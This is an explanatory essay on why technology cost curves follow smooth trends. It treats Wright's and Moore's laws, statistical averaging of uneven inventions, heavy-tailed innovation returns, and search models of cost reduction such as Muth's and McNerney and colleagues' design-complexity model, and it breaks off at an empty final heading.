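# Why technology cost curves are smooth though individual inventions are not

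## The two cost laws and the puzzle of their smoothness

A technology cost curve shows how the cost of one unit of a product (a watt of solar panel, a transistor, an airframe) changes over time or as manufacturers make more of it. For many technologies, the cost falls for decades by roughly the same percentage every year or with every doubling of total production. Two empirical rules describe this pattern. Wright's law, named after the aeronautical engineer Theodore Paul Wright, relates cost to the quantity made so far. Moore's law, named after the chip engineer Gordon Moore, relates progress to time. Both rules summarize data without explaining why costs fall.

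The pattern is odd because inventions are much less regular. One new process may cut the cost by a tenth of a per cent and another by half, and they may arrive a month or ten years apart. Economists, engineers and physicists all have reason to ask why the total still follows a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart. The question now also matters for artificial intelligence, where the computing power that developers use for training and the efficiency of their algorithms have also risen along fairly straight lines.

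### Wright's law

Wright was director of engineering at Curtiss-Wright, an American aircraft maker, when he published his graphs in 1936. As Mishina recounts in *Learning by New Experiences*, he plotted cost against an airplane's place in the production sequence, and the falling curve became a straight line on logarithmic scales. He had little data. One series covered fewer than 150 airplanes and another fewer than 40. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe his claim as a conjecture about a given model of airplane made in a given plant. Later researchers stretch it considerably by applying it to the whole world's output of a product.

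In its usual modern form the law concerns the cost c of the next unit once cumulative production, or experience, has reached z:

c(z) = c(1) × z^(−b)

Here c(1) is the cost of the first unit, and the exponent b sets how fast the cost falls. Doubling z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever the starting value of z. The learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b), as *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines it. A learning rate of 20% means 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b = −log₂(0.8), or about 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the cost then falls as follows.

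| Experience (units) | Cost of the unit | Fall since the previous doubling | Logarithm (base 10) of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | – | 2.000 |
| 2 | $80.00 | $20.00 | 1.903 |
| 4 | $64.00 | $16.00 | 1.806 |
| 8 | $51.20 | $12.80 | 1.709 |
| 16 | $40.96 | $10.24 | 1.612 |
| 1,024 | $10.74 | $2.68 | 1.031 |

Twenty per cent is a realistic figure for aircraft. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, reported that the fourth plane typically took 80% as much direct labour as the second, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth. Mishina's simplest estimate for the B-17 bombers that Boeing built in Seattle during the Second World War is higher, with b at 0.472, which means labour hours fell by 27.9% per doubling.

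Wright's original version instead used the average cost of all units made so far. In an example from GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of the cost-estimating guidance from the US Congress's auditors, the first 10 units cost an average of $100 each and the first 20 an average of $90, so units 11 to 20 averaged only $80. A sudden saving on the latest unit hardly changes the average for all units, so part of the smoothness of such a curve comes from the averaging.

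Wright gave several reasons for the fall in cost. Workers became more proficient and were disrupted by fewer changes, the time spent setting up machines was spread over more units, and better tooling let the factory use less-skilled workers. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. That name came later and implies that learning causes the fall, but the formula does not specify a cause.

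### Moore's law

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) observed that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component had been doubling roughly every year. There is a minimum because putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but beyond some point too many chips come out faulty and the cost per component rises again. The minimum was at 50 components in 1965, and Moore expected it to be at about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. The line behind this forecast went through only five points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

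The article also contained a forecast of cost: by 1970 a component would cost a tenth as much to make. A steady fall to a tenth in five years is a fall of 37% a year, and this is the form that researchers have since generalised to other technologies:

c(t) = c(0) × e^(−mt)

The constant m is the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of cost, which is 0.46 for Moore's forecast. In everyday use, "Moore's law" still refers to transistor counts, which chipmakers kept doubling about every two years through much deliberate effort.

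### Why the curves are straight, and what a logarithmic scale conceals

On an ordinary chart, a constant percentage fall gives a curve that drops steeply and then flattens out. In the table above, the first doubling cuts the cost by $20 and the tenth by $2.68. The last column falls by 0.097 at every doubling, because taking logarithms turns multiplication by 0.8 into subtraction of a constant. Equal subtractions at equal intervals make a straight line. Moore's law is straight when only the cost axis is logarithmic. Wright's law needs a logarithmic axis for experience as well, since log c = log c(1) − b log z.

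The same property makes it easy to overlook large changes. Solar panels are the most familiar case. Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023) lists their price per watt in constant dollars for each year from 1975 to 2022. The price fell by $28.54 between 1975 and 1976, and by 82 cents between 2011 and 2012. On a logarithmic chart the later drop is more than twice as tall, because it was 46% of the price and the earlier one only 25%. It still does not look dramatic, because the whole series runs from $115 to 26 cents, a factor of 450. On a chart ten centimetres high, a year in which the price nearly halved takes up one centimetre.

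Hirschmann describes a catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Its capacity grew in steps as engineers removed one bottleneck after another. When he plotted the days needed to process 100,000 barrels against the total processed so far, on logarithmic scales, he could draw a declining straight line through the points. The steps were still there, but they were small compared with the range of the chart.

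### Sahal's equivalence

The two laws seem to conflict. A technology that nobody produces still gets cheaper if Moore's law is causal, but not if Wright's is. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) describes innovation as endogenous in Wright's equation, meaning that it arises from production within the economy, and exogenous in Moore's. The difference is hard to see in data, for a reason Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979.

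Suppose that experience grows exponentially at the rate r, so that z(t) = z(0) × e^(rt). Putting this into Wright's formula gives

c(t) = c(1) × z(0)^(−b) × e^(−brt)

The factors before the exponential are constants, so the expression is Moore's law with m = br. A product with a 20% learning rate whose experience doubles every two years gets 20% cheaper every two years, or 10.6% every year, and both laws fit its price history equally well.

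Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated the three quantities for 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress*. A few of their figures show how closely the identity holds.

| Technology | Yearly growth of log experience (r) | Exponent (b) | b × r | Measured yearly fall in log cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 0.318 | 0.380 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| Transistors | 0.582 | 0.849 | 0.494 | 0.498 |
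| DRAM memory chips | 0.634 | 0.680 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Beer | 0.146 | 0.235 | 0.034 | 0.036 |
| Wind turbines | 0.357 | 0.071 | 0.025 | 0.038 |

Wind turbines fit worst. Their experience grew very unevenly, with yearly growth differing from the average by about as much as the average itself. The two laws diverge when growth is this uneven.

The situation is also uncommon. Production can fluctuate a good deal without disturbing the equivalence, because experience is a running total of production, and one bad year barely changes a total built up over decades. In Lafond and colleagues' data on primary aluminium, the yearly growth of log production typically departed from its average by 0.256, while the growth of log experience departed by only 0.040. They also derived an approximate rule for this smoothing, which implies that fluctuations in experience are a little over a fifth as large as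 those in production when production grows at 10% a year on average.

A good fit to Wright's law is therefore weak evidence that production lowers costs. If costs fall with time, as in Moore's law, and production happens to grow exponentially, Wright's law follows as a by-product. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* instead treats Moore's observation as a special case of Wright's law, but the algebra is consistent with either reading. Lower costs may also raise production, since cheaper products sell in larger numbers. Mishina notes that experience usually rises together with the rate of output, so it is hard to separate learning from economies of scale in a regression.

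Separating the two laws requires cases where production did not grow exponentially. If output is constant, each doubling of experience takes twice as long as the one before. Under Wright's law, costs then fall by a smaller percentage each year, whereas under Moore's law the percentage stays the same. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Magee and others on technologies whose costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by yearly patent output, did not grow exponentially. This is evidence against Wright's law, though patents measure experience rather differently from units made. Wartime production offers a cleaner test, because orders rose for reasons unrelated to price. In ordinary forecasting, the two laws perform almost equally well.

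### Three meanings of "smooth"

Over the 47 years of Gapminder's series, the price of solar panels fell by an average of 12% a year, while cumulative capacity grew from about half a megawatt to more than a million megawatts, nearly 21 doublings. Our World in Data gives an average learning rate of 20% across many studies. The exponent that Lafond and colleagues estimated corresponds to 23%, and the first and last points of Gapminder's series give 25%. Manufacturers changed their factories, materials and the panels themselves during those decades, yet the chart looks like a line with some wobble.

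Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) combines three sources and, from 2010 onward, uses benchmark prices for panels sold in Europe. Because these are prices, not production costs, some of the wobble may come from profit margins rather than technology.

How smooth the line is depends on what the word means, and people who discuss cost curves often run three meanings together.

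**Small yearly deviations.** A cost curve is smooth in this sense if its volatility, the typical departure from the average yearly change in log cost, is small compared with its drift, the average change. Solar panel prices are not smooth by this measure, since Lafond and colleagues put the drift at −0.121 and the volatility at 0.153. The price rose from 1988 to 1990 and again from 2004 to 2007. Transistor prices are much smoother, with a drift of −0.498 and a volatility of 0.240, a little under half the size of the drift. The solar line looks straight only over a long period, such as forty years, because the drift accumulates while good and bad years partly cancel.

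**A stable long-run rate.** In this sense, a cost curve is smooth if its slope stays the same from one long period to the next. If we split the solar series at 1998, the price falls by about 12% a year in each half. But other splits give very different rates. The price fell by 18% a year from 1975 to 1987, by 4% a year over the following twenty years, and by more than 17% a year from 2007 to 2022. Learning rates, which measure the fall in price against experience instead of time, also differ across these three periods, at 27%, 13% and 34%. These dates bring out the contrast and so exaggerate it somewhat, but a twenty-year slowdown is more than yearly noise.

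Progress is lumpy if a few improvement steps make up most of the total. No single year does so in the solar price series. The largest yearly fall, 46% in 2011–12, equals nearly five years of average progress but only about a tenth of the entire fall in log price. Yearly prices are only indirect evidence about inventions, however, because a single invention that reaches the market over ten years leaves no jump in the price record, and one year's fall can have many causes.

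These properties can occur separately. A technology may improve by 5% a year for thirty years and then by 1% a year for thirty more. Its progress has tiny deviations and no jumps, but its rate is not stable. Another technology may owe most of its progress to a few breakthroughs and still have a stable long-run rate because they happen to come at even intervals.

Some of the smoothness may also come from the choice of examples. Our World in Data says that most technologies, including bicycles and fridges, do not follow Wright's law. Lafond and colleagues caution that their database is not a representative sample, because it comes from experience curves that other researchers had already published. This selection makes straight lines look more common than they are, but it does not explain how solar panels could get cheaper by a factor of 450 while staying so close to a straight line.

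There are four main candidate explanations. The first is averaging. The cost of a product combines the costs of many parts and the effects of many separate improvements, so large and small steps, and early and late ones, partly even out. The second is search. Engineers try many variants and combinations and keep the best so far, and the best of many trials can improve at a predictable pace even though each trial is a matter of luck. The third is steady inputs. Firms and governments raise their spending on research and factories at a fairly constant rate, so costs fall steadily. The fourth is slow adoption. Factories take up a new method gradually, as their old equipment wears out, so a sudden invention lowers the average cost over many years.

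## Statistical theory: when many uneven improvements add up to a steady trend

Averaging is the simplest of the four explanations because it requires no theory of how engineers find improvements. An insurer cannot tell whose house will burn down, but it can predict next year's claims fairly well if it insures many houses, if they are not all on the same street, and if no single house is worth as much as all the others combined. Irregular inventions add up to a steady cost curve under similar conditions.

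### A sum of random steps

Suppose that improvements to a product arrive at random times, at a constant average rate, and that each one lowers the natural logarithm of cost by a random amount, called a step. Let N be the expected number of steps in some period, μ the average step, and σ the standard deviation of step size. Because the steps add up, the expected fall in log cost is Nμ.

The actual fall can differ from this because more or fewer steps arrive than expected, or because the steps are larger or smaller than usual. When arrivals are independent of one another, their number has a variance of N (the Poisson distribution). Each extra or missing step is worth μ on average, so the uncertain number contributes Nμ² to the variance of the total, and the uncertain sizes contribute Nσ². With c for the ratio σ/μ,

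variance of the total = Nμ² + Nσ² = Nμ²(1 + c²)

The square root of this, divided by the expected total Nμ, is the relative spread:

relative spread = √((1 + c²)/N)

| Expected number of steps (N) | All steps equal (c = 0) | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 71% | 158% |
| 25 | 20% | 28% | 63% |
| 100 | 10% | 14% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 4% | 10% |

A value of c = 1 allows for quite uneven inventions. In the exponential distribution, for example, which has c = 1, about one step in twenty is more than three times the average. If four such improvements arrive in an average year, progress is erratic from year to year but fairly regular from one quarter-century to the next. The total for a single year typically differs from its expected value by about 71%, and the total for 25 years by about 14%.

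The cost can be hard to forecast even when the relative spread is small. Suppose the average step lowers log cost by 0.05, a cut of about 5%. A hundred steps then divide the cost by 148, and one standard deviation of the total is 0.71 in log cost, a factor of two. An error of that size looks modest on a logarithmic chart, but it can mean that a manufacturer's product costs twice as much as planned. Nothing in the model pulls the cost back to the old line after a run of good or bad luck.

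The model also assumes that the arrival rate and average size of improvements are constant. It can explain why progress stays near its average rate, but not why that average should last for decades. From 1987 to 2007, solar panel prices fell more slowly than the model predicts, by more than two standard deviations given their drift and volatility. Even allowing for the choice of dates, the underlying rate may well have changed. Search models, which derive the size of each improvement from engineers' trials, are meant to explain the rate itself.

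### Cost shares and the effective number

Most products consist of parts that improve separately. Energy modellers therefore use composite learning curves, which *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes as sums over components, each with its own falling cost. An improvement to one part affects the total in proportion to that part's cost share. Halving the cost of a part with a 10% share cuts the total by 5%, and even making the part free would cut it by only 10%. A major invention in one part may therefore have little noticeable effect on the product's price.

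Each part's share of a product's cost changes as the parts improve. If a product costs $100 and half of that is for one part whose cost keeps halving while the rest stays the same, that part's share falls to a third after the first halving and a fifth after the second.

| Halvings of the part | Cost of the part | Cost of the product | Part's cost share | Fall in the product's cost since the last halving |
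|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.00 | $100.00 | 50% | – |
| 1 | $25.00 | $75.00 | 33% | 25% |
| 2 | $12.50 | $62.50 | 20% | 17% |
| 3 | $6.25 | $56.25 | 11% | 10% |
| 4 | $3.13 | $53.13 | 6% | 6% |

The part improves as fast at the end as at the beginning, but the product's cost levels off at $50. To keep it falling, engineers must improve the other half. They have more reason to do so over time, because a 10% saving there cuts the product's cost by 5% at the start but by 9.4% after the first part's cost has halved four times. This shift of effort helps keep a cost curve straight if the neglected parts can be improved, but sometimes they cannot. In the model from *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009), where changing one component means changing others too, a few components can become bottlenecks for the whole design.

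When parts have unequal shares of the total cost, the number of parts overstates how much their fluctuations average out. The effective number, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, corrects for this. If ten parts each account for 10% of the cost, the squared shares add up to 0.1 and the effective number is 10. If one part accounts for half the cost and ten others for 5% each, the sum is 0.25 + 10 × 0.0025 = 0.275 and the effective number is 3.6. If all parts fluctuate independently and by the same typical percentage, the total fluctuates by that percentage divided by the square root of the effective number. This is 32% of a single part's fluctuation for the ten equal parts and 52% for the eleven unequal ones.

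The same measure applies to improvement steps. When the number of steps N is large, the effective number is about N/(1 + c²), so a hundred steps with c = 1 count as fifty equal ones. The relative spread is again one over the square root of the effective number. By this measure, the drift and volatility of solar panel prices correspond to about 29 equal steps in 47 years. The true number is probably higher, because some of the volatility may come from changes in profit margins.

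### Correlated improvements

So far the steps have been independent. If the costs of n equal parts rise and fall together with a correlation ρ, the fluctuation of the total, as a fraction of a single part's, is

√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

If parts have a correlation of ρ, their combined fluctuation relative to that of a single part approaches √ρ, rather than zero, as the number of parts grows. With a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred parts fluctuate 33% as much as one part, compared with 10% if they were independent, and adding more parts can't bring the figure below about 32%. Any product with this correlation has an effective number of independent parts below ten.

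According to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, the learning rates of components are often correlated, which complicates estimates of uncertainty. The paper also traces much of the historical improvement in solar panels to spillovers from the semiconductor industry. An advance of that kind can lower the cost of several parts at the same time.

Steps can also bunch in time, for instance when a new material makes a series of refinements possible. If a hundred steps with c = 1 arrive in ten bursts of ten, the relative spread rises from 14% to 33%. The number of patents or engineering changes behind a cost curve is therefore a poor guide to how smooth it should be.

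### Heavy tails and the largest contributor

The formula for the relative spread requires a finite c, which some distributions lack. In a power-law distribution, the chance that a step is larger than x is proportional to x^(−ζ). The smaller the tail exponent ζ, the more of the total comes from a few huge steps. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) derives how slowly the relative spread then shrinks as steps are added. The paper is about firms and the economy, but the same mathematics applies to steps and their sum.

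| Tail exponent ζ | Relative spread shrinks in proportion to | To halve the spread, N must grow |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 1/√N | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 1/N^(1/3) | 8 times |
| 1.1 | 1/N^(1/11) | about 2,000 times |
| 1 | 1/ln N | to its own square |

This happens because the largest item keeps a large share of the sum. By a rule of thumb in Gabaix's proof, the size of the i-th largest item is proportional to i^(−1/ζ). At ζ = 1, the sizes are in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the largest of a hundred items makes up 19% of the total, and the largest of a million still makes up 7%. At ζ = 0.5, the proportions are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the largest item makes up about 61% of the total however many others there are.

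Gabaix found that the ups and downs of single firms cancel out far less in a large economy than economists had commonly reasoned. If a million equal firms each fluctuate independently by 12% a year, their combined output fluctuates by only 0.012%. But American firm sizes follow a power law with an exponent very close to 1, and by Gabaix's calculation a million firms with such sizes would produce fluctuations of about 1.4%. A large firm's percentage fluctuations also stay about the same as the firm grows. When Walmart doubles its number of supermarkets, for example, the same management decisions affect the new ones and the old.

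In the American economy, the hundred largest firms had sales equal to 29% of GDP on average. Although the country had millions of firms, sales in 2008 were as concentrated as if there were about 356 of equal size. To test whether this concentration matters, Gabaix took each large firm's growth in sales per worker, subtracted the large firms' average growth, and weighted the result by the firm's sales. The weighted sum accounted for about a third of the variation in GDP growth. The subtraction may not remove every common influence, since a very large firm can respond more strongly than others to the state of the economy. But the hundred firms' growth rates were only weakly correlated, at 0.02 to 0.07 depending on the measure. *Firms, Destinations and Aggregate Fluctuations*, by Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Mejean, used data on all French firms from 1990 to 2007 and also found that firm-specific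 changes mattered, about as much for the volatility of total sales as changes common to a sector or the country.

### How skewed are inventions?

In a cost curve, a dominant invention would play the role of Walmart. The best evidence on how unequal inventions are comes from the money they earn. In *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000) used eight data sets on patents, university licences, start-up companies and drugs. For the largest, they surveyed the owners of German patents that were applied for in 1977 and kept in force, despite rising fees, until they expired in 1995.

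| Data set | Number of cases | Share of value in the top 10% | Estimated tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents of German origin | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| Patents of US origin | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard patent licences | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Licences of six US universities (1994) | 411 | 92% | 0.65 |
| Start-ups in the Venture Economics sample | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
| New drugs of the 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
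| New drugs of the early 1980s | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

Only the drugs have an exponent above 1. Below 1, a pure power law has no finite mean, and the average of a sample does not converge as the sample grows. Scherer and Harhoff (2000) therefore warn in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* that even a large portfolio of projects leaves substantial variability in the total return.

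The spread in value is a little less extreme than the exponents suggest. Scherer and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of value follows a bell curve, usually fits better than a power law. A lognormal has a finite c, so averaging eventually works, but it may take a very large number of steps. A top-tenth share of 48%, as for the later drugs, corresponds to a c of about 1.9, and some 230 steps reduce the relative spread to 14%. A share of 88%, as for the German patents, corresponds to a c of about 20. Reaching 14% then takes around 21,000 steps, and few products can have had that many separate inventions.

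If cost steps were as unequal as these returns, smooth cost curves would be very hard to explain by averaging, but there are two good reasons to think they are less unequal. First, the money an invention earns depends on the size of its market. A process that saves 1% of costs is worth a hundred times as much in an industry with a hundred times the sales, but it is the same step on a cost curve. Second, a component's share of total cost limits how far an improvement to it can lower log cost, while a patent on that improvement may earn almost any amount. This limit does not apply when an invention replaces the whole design.

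Luck in bringing projects to market does not seem to explain the skewness. Scherer and colleagues simulated 156 firms with equally promising projects. Each project had to succeed technically, reach the market and then make a profit, with odds taken from a survey of industrial research. The top tenth received only 23.8% of the profits. They inferred that real projects differ greatly in their potential profit, though this again depends partly on the size of the market.

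Software experiments measure improvement more directly. Microsoft's search engine Bing tests most changes by showing the old version to some users and the new version to others. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 1,505 such experiments and found tails so heavy that the variance of the true effects appears to be infinite. Their 2019 paper, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, gives an estimate equivalent to a tail exponent of 1.31 for percentage changes in a key performance measure. With that exponent, halving the relative spread takes about 19 times as many steps, rather than the four times needed when the variance is finite. According to *The inequality of A/B testing*, which quotes their work, the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains. Bing was a mature product and most of the changes were tiny, so progress can be lumpy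 without dramatic breakthroughs, as long as some steps are much larger than the rest. The results may not carry over to factories, but they make it unsafe to assume that engineering improvements are of roughly similar size.

### Averages that follow a law no individual follows

Averaging can also change the shape of a curve. In psychology, the "power law of practice" is the finding that people's speed at a task improves with practice along a power law, the same form as Wright's law. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort disputed this in 2000. They reported that individual learners follow exponential curves, on which performance improves by a constant percentage with each round of practice, and that the power law appeared when researchers averaged over people who learned at different rates.

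An example with two learners shows how this happens. Both start with 100 errors. One halves its errors in every session and the other cuts them by 10%. Their average falls to 70 after one session, 53 after two and 43 after three, drops of 30%, 24% and 19%. In the eleventh session, it falls by only 10%. Both learners still improve at their original rates, but the fast one has almost no errors left, so the average depends almost entirely on the slow one.

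*Power laws of learning and forgetting* gives a proof for large groups. If each learner's errors fall as e^(−μt), where μ is now the learner's rate and t the amount of practice, and if the rates follow a gamma distribution (a flexible family of skewed curves) with shape a and scale b, the average is exactly

(1 + bt)^(−a)

which is a power law once t is large. Two quite different distributions of rates, the uniform and the half-normal, also lead to power laws. In simulated experiments with 20 rounds of practice, a power law fitted the average better than an exponential as soon as there were more than a few learners.

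How individuals improve is less settled. *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) attributes the old power law to averaging and favours an exponential with a delayed start in a clear majority of the types of experiment it covers. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, examined 25,280 individual records and found that several power laws joined end to end fitted better than a single one. Performance often dipped briefly at the joins and then rose above its earlier level. Laboratory animals can improve even more abruptly. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022) point out in *Slow or sudden* that when animals each master a task suddenly but at different times, the group average rises gradually. Lining up the records at the moment each animal reaches a set standard makes the sudden step visible again.

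Industry cost figures are averages of this kind, over plants, firms and machines of different ages. An industry's curve can therefore be smooth even if its plants improve in jumps at different dates. To see the jumps, an analyst has to line up the plants by the date of each one's change, not by calendar year. The industry average can also fit Wright's law well when no plant follows it. Suppose each plant's unit cost falls exponentially with its own experience, and all plants expand in step. If their learning rates follow a gamma distribution with a = 0.32, the industry average approaches a Wright curve with a learning rate of 20%. The exponent then describes how much the plants' rates differ, not how fast any plant learns. Data from a single plant reduce this problem but do not remove it, because the labour hours for one airplane are a sum over many operations. *Power laws of learning and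 forgetting* makes the same point about a single student whose score covers many items of unequal difficulty.

For Moore's law, the effect works in the opposite direction. If every part of a product became cheaper by a constant percentage each year, but at different rates, the total cost would fall more and more slowly, until its rate of decline matched that of the slowest part. On a logarithmic chart, the line would bend upward. For a cost to keep falling at a constant yearly rate for decades, engineers must therefore speed up work on the parts that lag behind or replace them.

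## Search models: cost as the best result of many trials

The averaging model takes the number and size of improvements as given. Search models derive both from a simpler process, in which engineers try one method after another and keep the cheapest. Most trials fail, and the cost at any moment is the lowest found so far.

### Muth's random search

Muth (1986) used this idea in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* to explain Wright's law, also called the manufacturing progress function. In this theory, a producer draws methods at random from a fixed population of technological possibilities and switches only when a new method costs less than the current one.

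To see why this leads to a power law, let the most expensive method cost 1, and suppose that a random method costs less than x with probability x^γ. The exponent γ measures how rare cheap methods are. If γ = 1, all costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and one method in ten costs less than 0.1. If γ = 3, only one in a thousand does. The lowest of n costs is above x only if all n of them are:

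chance that the lowest cost exceeds x = (1 − x^γ)^n ≈ e^(−n·x^γ)

The approximation holds when x is small. On the right, n and x appear only in the product n·x^γ, so if n doubles, the probability stays the same for an x that is smaller by the factor 2^(−1/γ). The whole distribution of the lowest cost therefore shifts down by this factor with every doubling, and a typical lowest cost is proportional to

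n^(−1/γ)

This is Wright's law with b = 1/γ and with trials in place of units produced. For γ = 1, the average lowest cost is exactly 1/(1 + n), so after many trials it halves with each doubling of n. For γ = 3, it falls by 21% per doubling, close to the usual figure for aircraft. Only the shape of the distribution near zero matters, because after many trials the best method is far cheaper than most others.

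James McNerney, Doyne Farmer, Sid Redner and Jessika Trancik give a more intuitive argument for γ = 1 in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*. If the current method costs c, a new one is cheaper with probability c, and a cheaper one costs c/2 on average. Each success therefore roughly halves the cost and roughly doubles the number of trials needed for the next success. Because both change by a constant percentage, cost plotted against the number of trials follows a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

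### Rare improvements, evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis

Each of the first n trials is equally likely to be the best, so the nth trial beats all earlier ones with probability 1/n. The expected number of such records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) shows that this sum is about ln n + 0.577 for large n. A thousand trials yield about 7.5 records on average, counting the first trial, so the producer changes methods only six or seven times.

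| Trials | Chance that the last one is an improvement | Improvements expected after the first trial | Average lowest cost, γ = 1 | Average lowest cost, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.9 | 0.091 | 0.406 |
| 100 | 1% | 4.2 | 0.0099 | 0.192 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.5 | 0.0010 | 0.089 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 8.8 | 0.0001 | 0.041 |

Each tenfold increase in trials adds about 2.3 improvements, and each doubling about 0.69, whether the producer has made a hundred trials or a million. These numbers do not depend on γ, which affects only how large the improvements are. Records are independent of one another, and on a logarithmic time scale they form a Poisson process, as *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures* (2012) points out. Improvements therefore arrive at random, as in the averaging model, but at a constant rate per doubling of trials instead of per year.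 If a firm runs the same number of trials every year, its improvements become rarer. They arrive at a constant yearly rate only if the number of trials grows exponentially.

The model also implies that each improvement lowers the logarithm of cost by an exponentially distributed amount with mean 1/γ. This is the c = 1 case of the averaging model, in which steps are uneven, but far less so than the returns on patents.

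In a search through a fixed pool, a lucky find leaves fewer better methods to discover, so the next wait tends to be longer. This pulls the cost back toward its old line, which does not happen in the averaging model. By the formula for the lowest cost, the standard deviation of its logarithm settles at 1.28/γ as trials accumulate. For γ = 3 this is 0.43, or a factor of 1.5 in cost. The cost keeps falling while its typical departure from the line stays the same size, so a long history looks straighter than a short one.

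The waits can still be very long. After an improvement at trial n, the chance that no other comes before trial m is about n/m. The number of trials therefore has an even chance of doubling before the next improvement, and a one-in-ten chance of growing tenfold. Wergen notes that the average wait between records is infinite, because a few waits are extremely long. In an industry whose trials double every two years, one wait in ten lasts more than six and a half years.

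A single search produces too few improvements to explain the smooth cost curves of most industries. Cumulative solar capacity doubled nearly 21 times between 1975 and 2022. If the number of trials had grown in proportion to capacity, a single search would have produced about 15 improvements, and manufacturers surely made many more. A realistic model needs many parts, with separate trials for each.

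Muth's theory accounts for some facts that Wright's formula leaves out. Costs fall more slowly at first than the later power law would suggest, improvements come irregularly, and the fall eventually stops. Costs fall slowly at first if the producer starts with a fairly good method, because many trials then fail before the first success. If the pool of methods is limited, the fall must end once the producer finds the cheapest one.

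### Production recipes

Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues (2000), in *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation*, extended the search to many connected operations. They define a recipe as the complete description of the engineering process behind a product. Changing one operation also changes the cost of others. For instance, a factory might save time with a faster-setting glue but then have to clean the surfaces more thoroughly. A trial is therefore a new version of the whole recipe, and a change that lowers the cost of one operation may raise the total cost.

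The model's six parameters include the number of units the factory makes per attempted change, the number of available versions of each operation, and the search distance, which is how far a new recipe may differ from the current one. A factory that changes only one operation at a time and has few versions to choose from can get stuck with a recipe that no single change improves.

Auerswald and colleagues simulated the model and matched observed experience curves by choosing suitable parameters. This match is weak evidence for the model, because a model with six parameters can fit a Wright curve, which has only two (a starting cost and a slope), in many ways. The simulated curves also looked like power laws only in some circumstances, as McNerney and colleagues note.

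### Design complexity

McNerney and colleagues simplified the recipes model enough to solve it approximately with algebra. They assumed every component has unlimited possible versions, so the search never gets stuck, and counted one trial per unit of output.

In their model, a product's cost is the sum of the costs of its components. A component can be a physical part or a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which a factory may do first with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. A table called a design structure matrix records which components a change to any given component affects. In the simplest version, each change affects the same number of components, d: the one that engineers set out to change and d − 1 others. Together they form a cluster. Each trial then has four steps:

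1. Choose a component at random.
2. Look up its cluster in the matrix.
3. Draw a new cost at random for every component in the cluster.
4. Adopt all the new costs if their sum is lower than the cluster's current cost. Otherwise keep all the old ones.

Suppose a cluster has two components, which cost 0.30 and 0.20. A trial that changes these costs to 0.05 and 0.60 fails because it raises the total from 0.50 to 0.65, and the engineers cannot adopt one change without the other.

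The larger the cluster, the harder it is to improve. The new costs add up to less than the current cost C only if all of them are low at the same time. If C is small, each new cost is low enough with a probability proportional to C^γ, so all d of them are with a probability proportional to C^(γd). When the cost has halved, success is less likely by a factor of 2^(γd), and the next halving takes about 2^(γd) times as many trials as the last. In the long run, cost is therefore proportional to the number of trials raised to the power −1/(γd), which gives

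b = 1/(γd)

| γd | Exponent b | Learning rate per doubling of trials | Growth in trials needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 2 times |
| 2 | 0.50 | 29% | 4 times |
| 3 | 0.33 | 21% | 8 times |
| 4 | 0.25 | 16% | 16 times |
| 6 | 0.17 | 11% | 64 times |
| 10 | 0.10 | 7% | 1,024 times |

This formula does not include the total number of components. In a product with more components, each one gets a smaller share of the trials, which prolongs the flat early part of the curve but leaves the later slope unchanged.

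Real designs have clusters of different sizes, and a component may belong to several. Each component improves mostly through its smallest cluster, because redesigns of small clusters succeed most often. If a motor's casing belongs to clusters of two and five components, while its winding belongs only to clusters of four and six, the casing improves at the rate for d = 2 and the winding at the rate for d = 4. Because the casing gets cheaper faster, the winding makes up a growing share of the total cost, until the motor as a whole improves no faster than the winding.

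The winding is the bottleneck. Each component has a smallest cluster that contains it, and the design complexity d* is the size of the largest of these clusters. The long-run exponent is 1/(γd*). With γ = 1, the winding alone lowers the motor's learning rate from 29% to 16%. Engineers could raise the rate by redesigning the motor so that a change to the winding affects fewer other components. Simplifying the connections among the other parts would not change the long-run rate.

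### Single histories and averages

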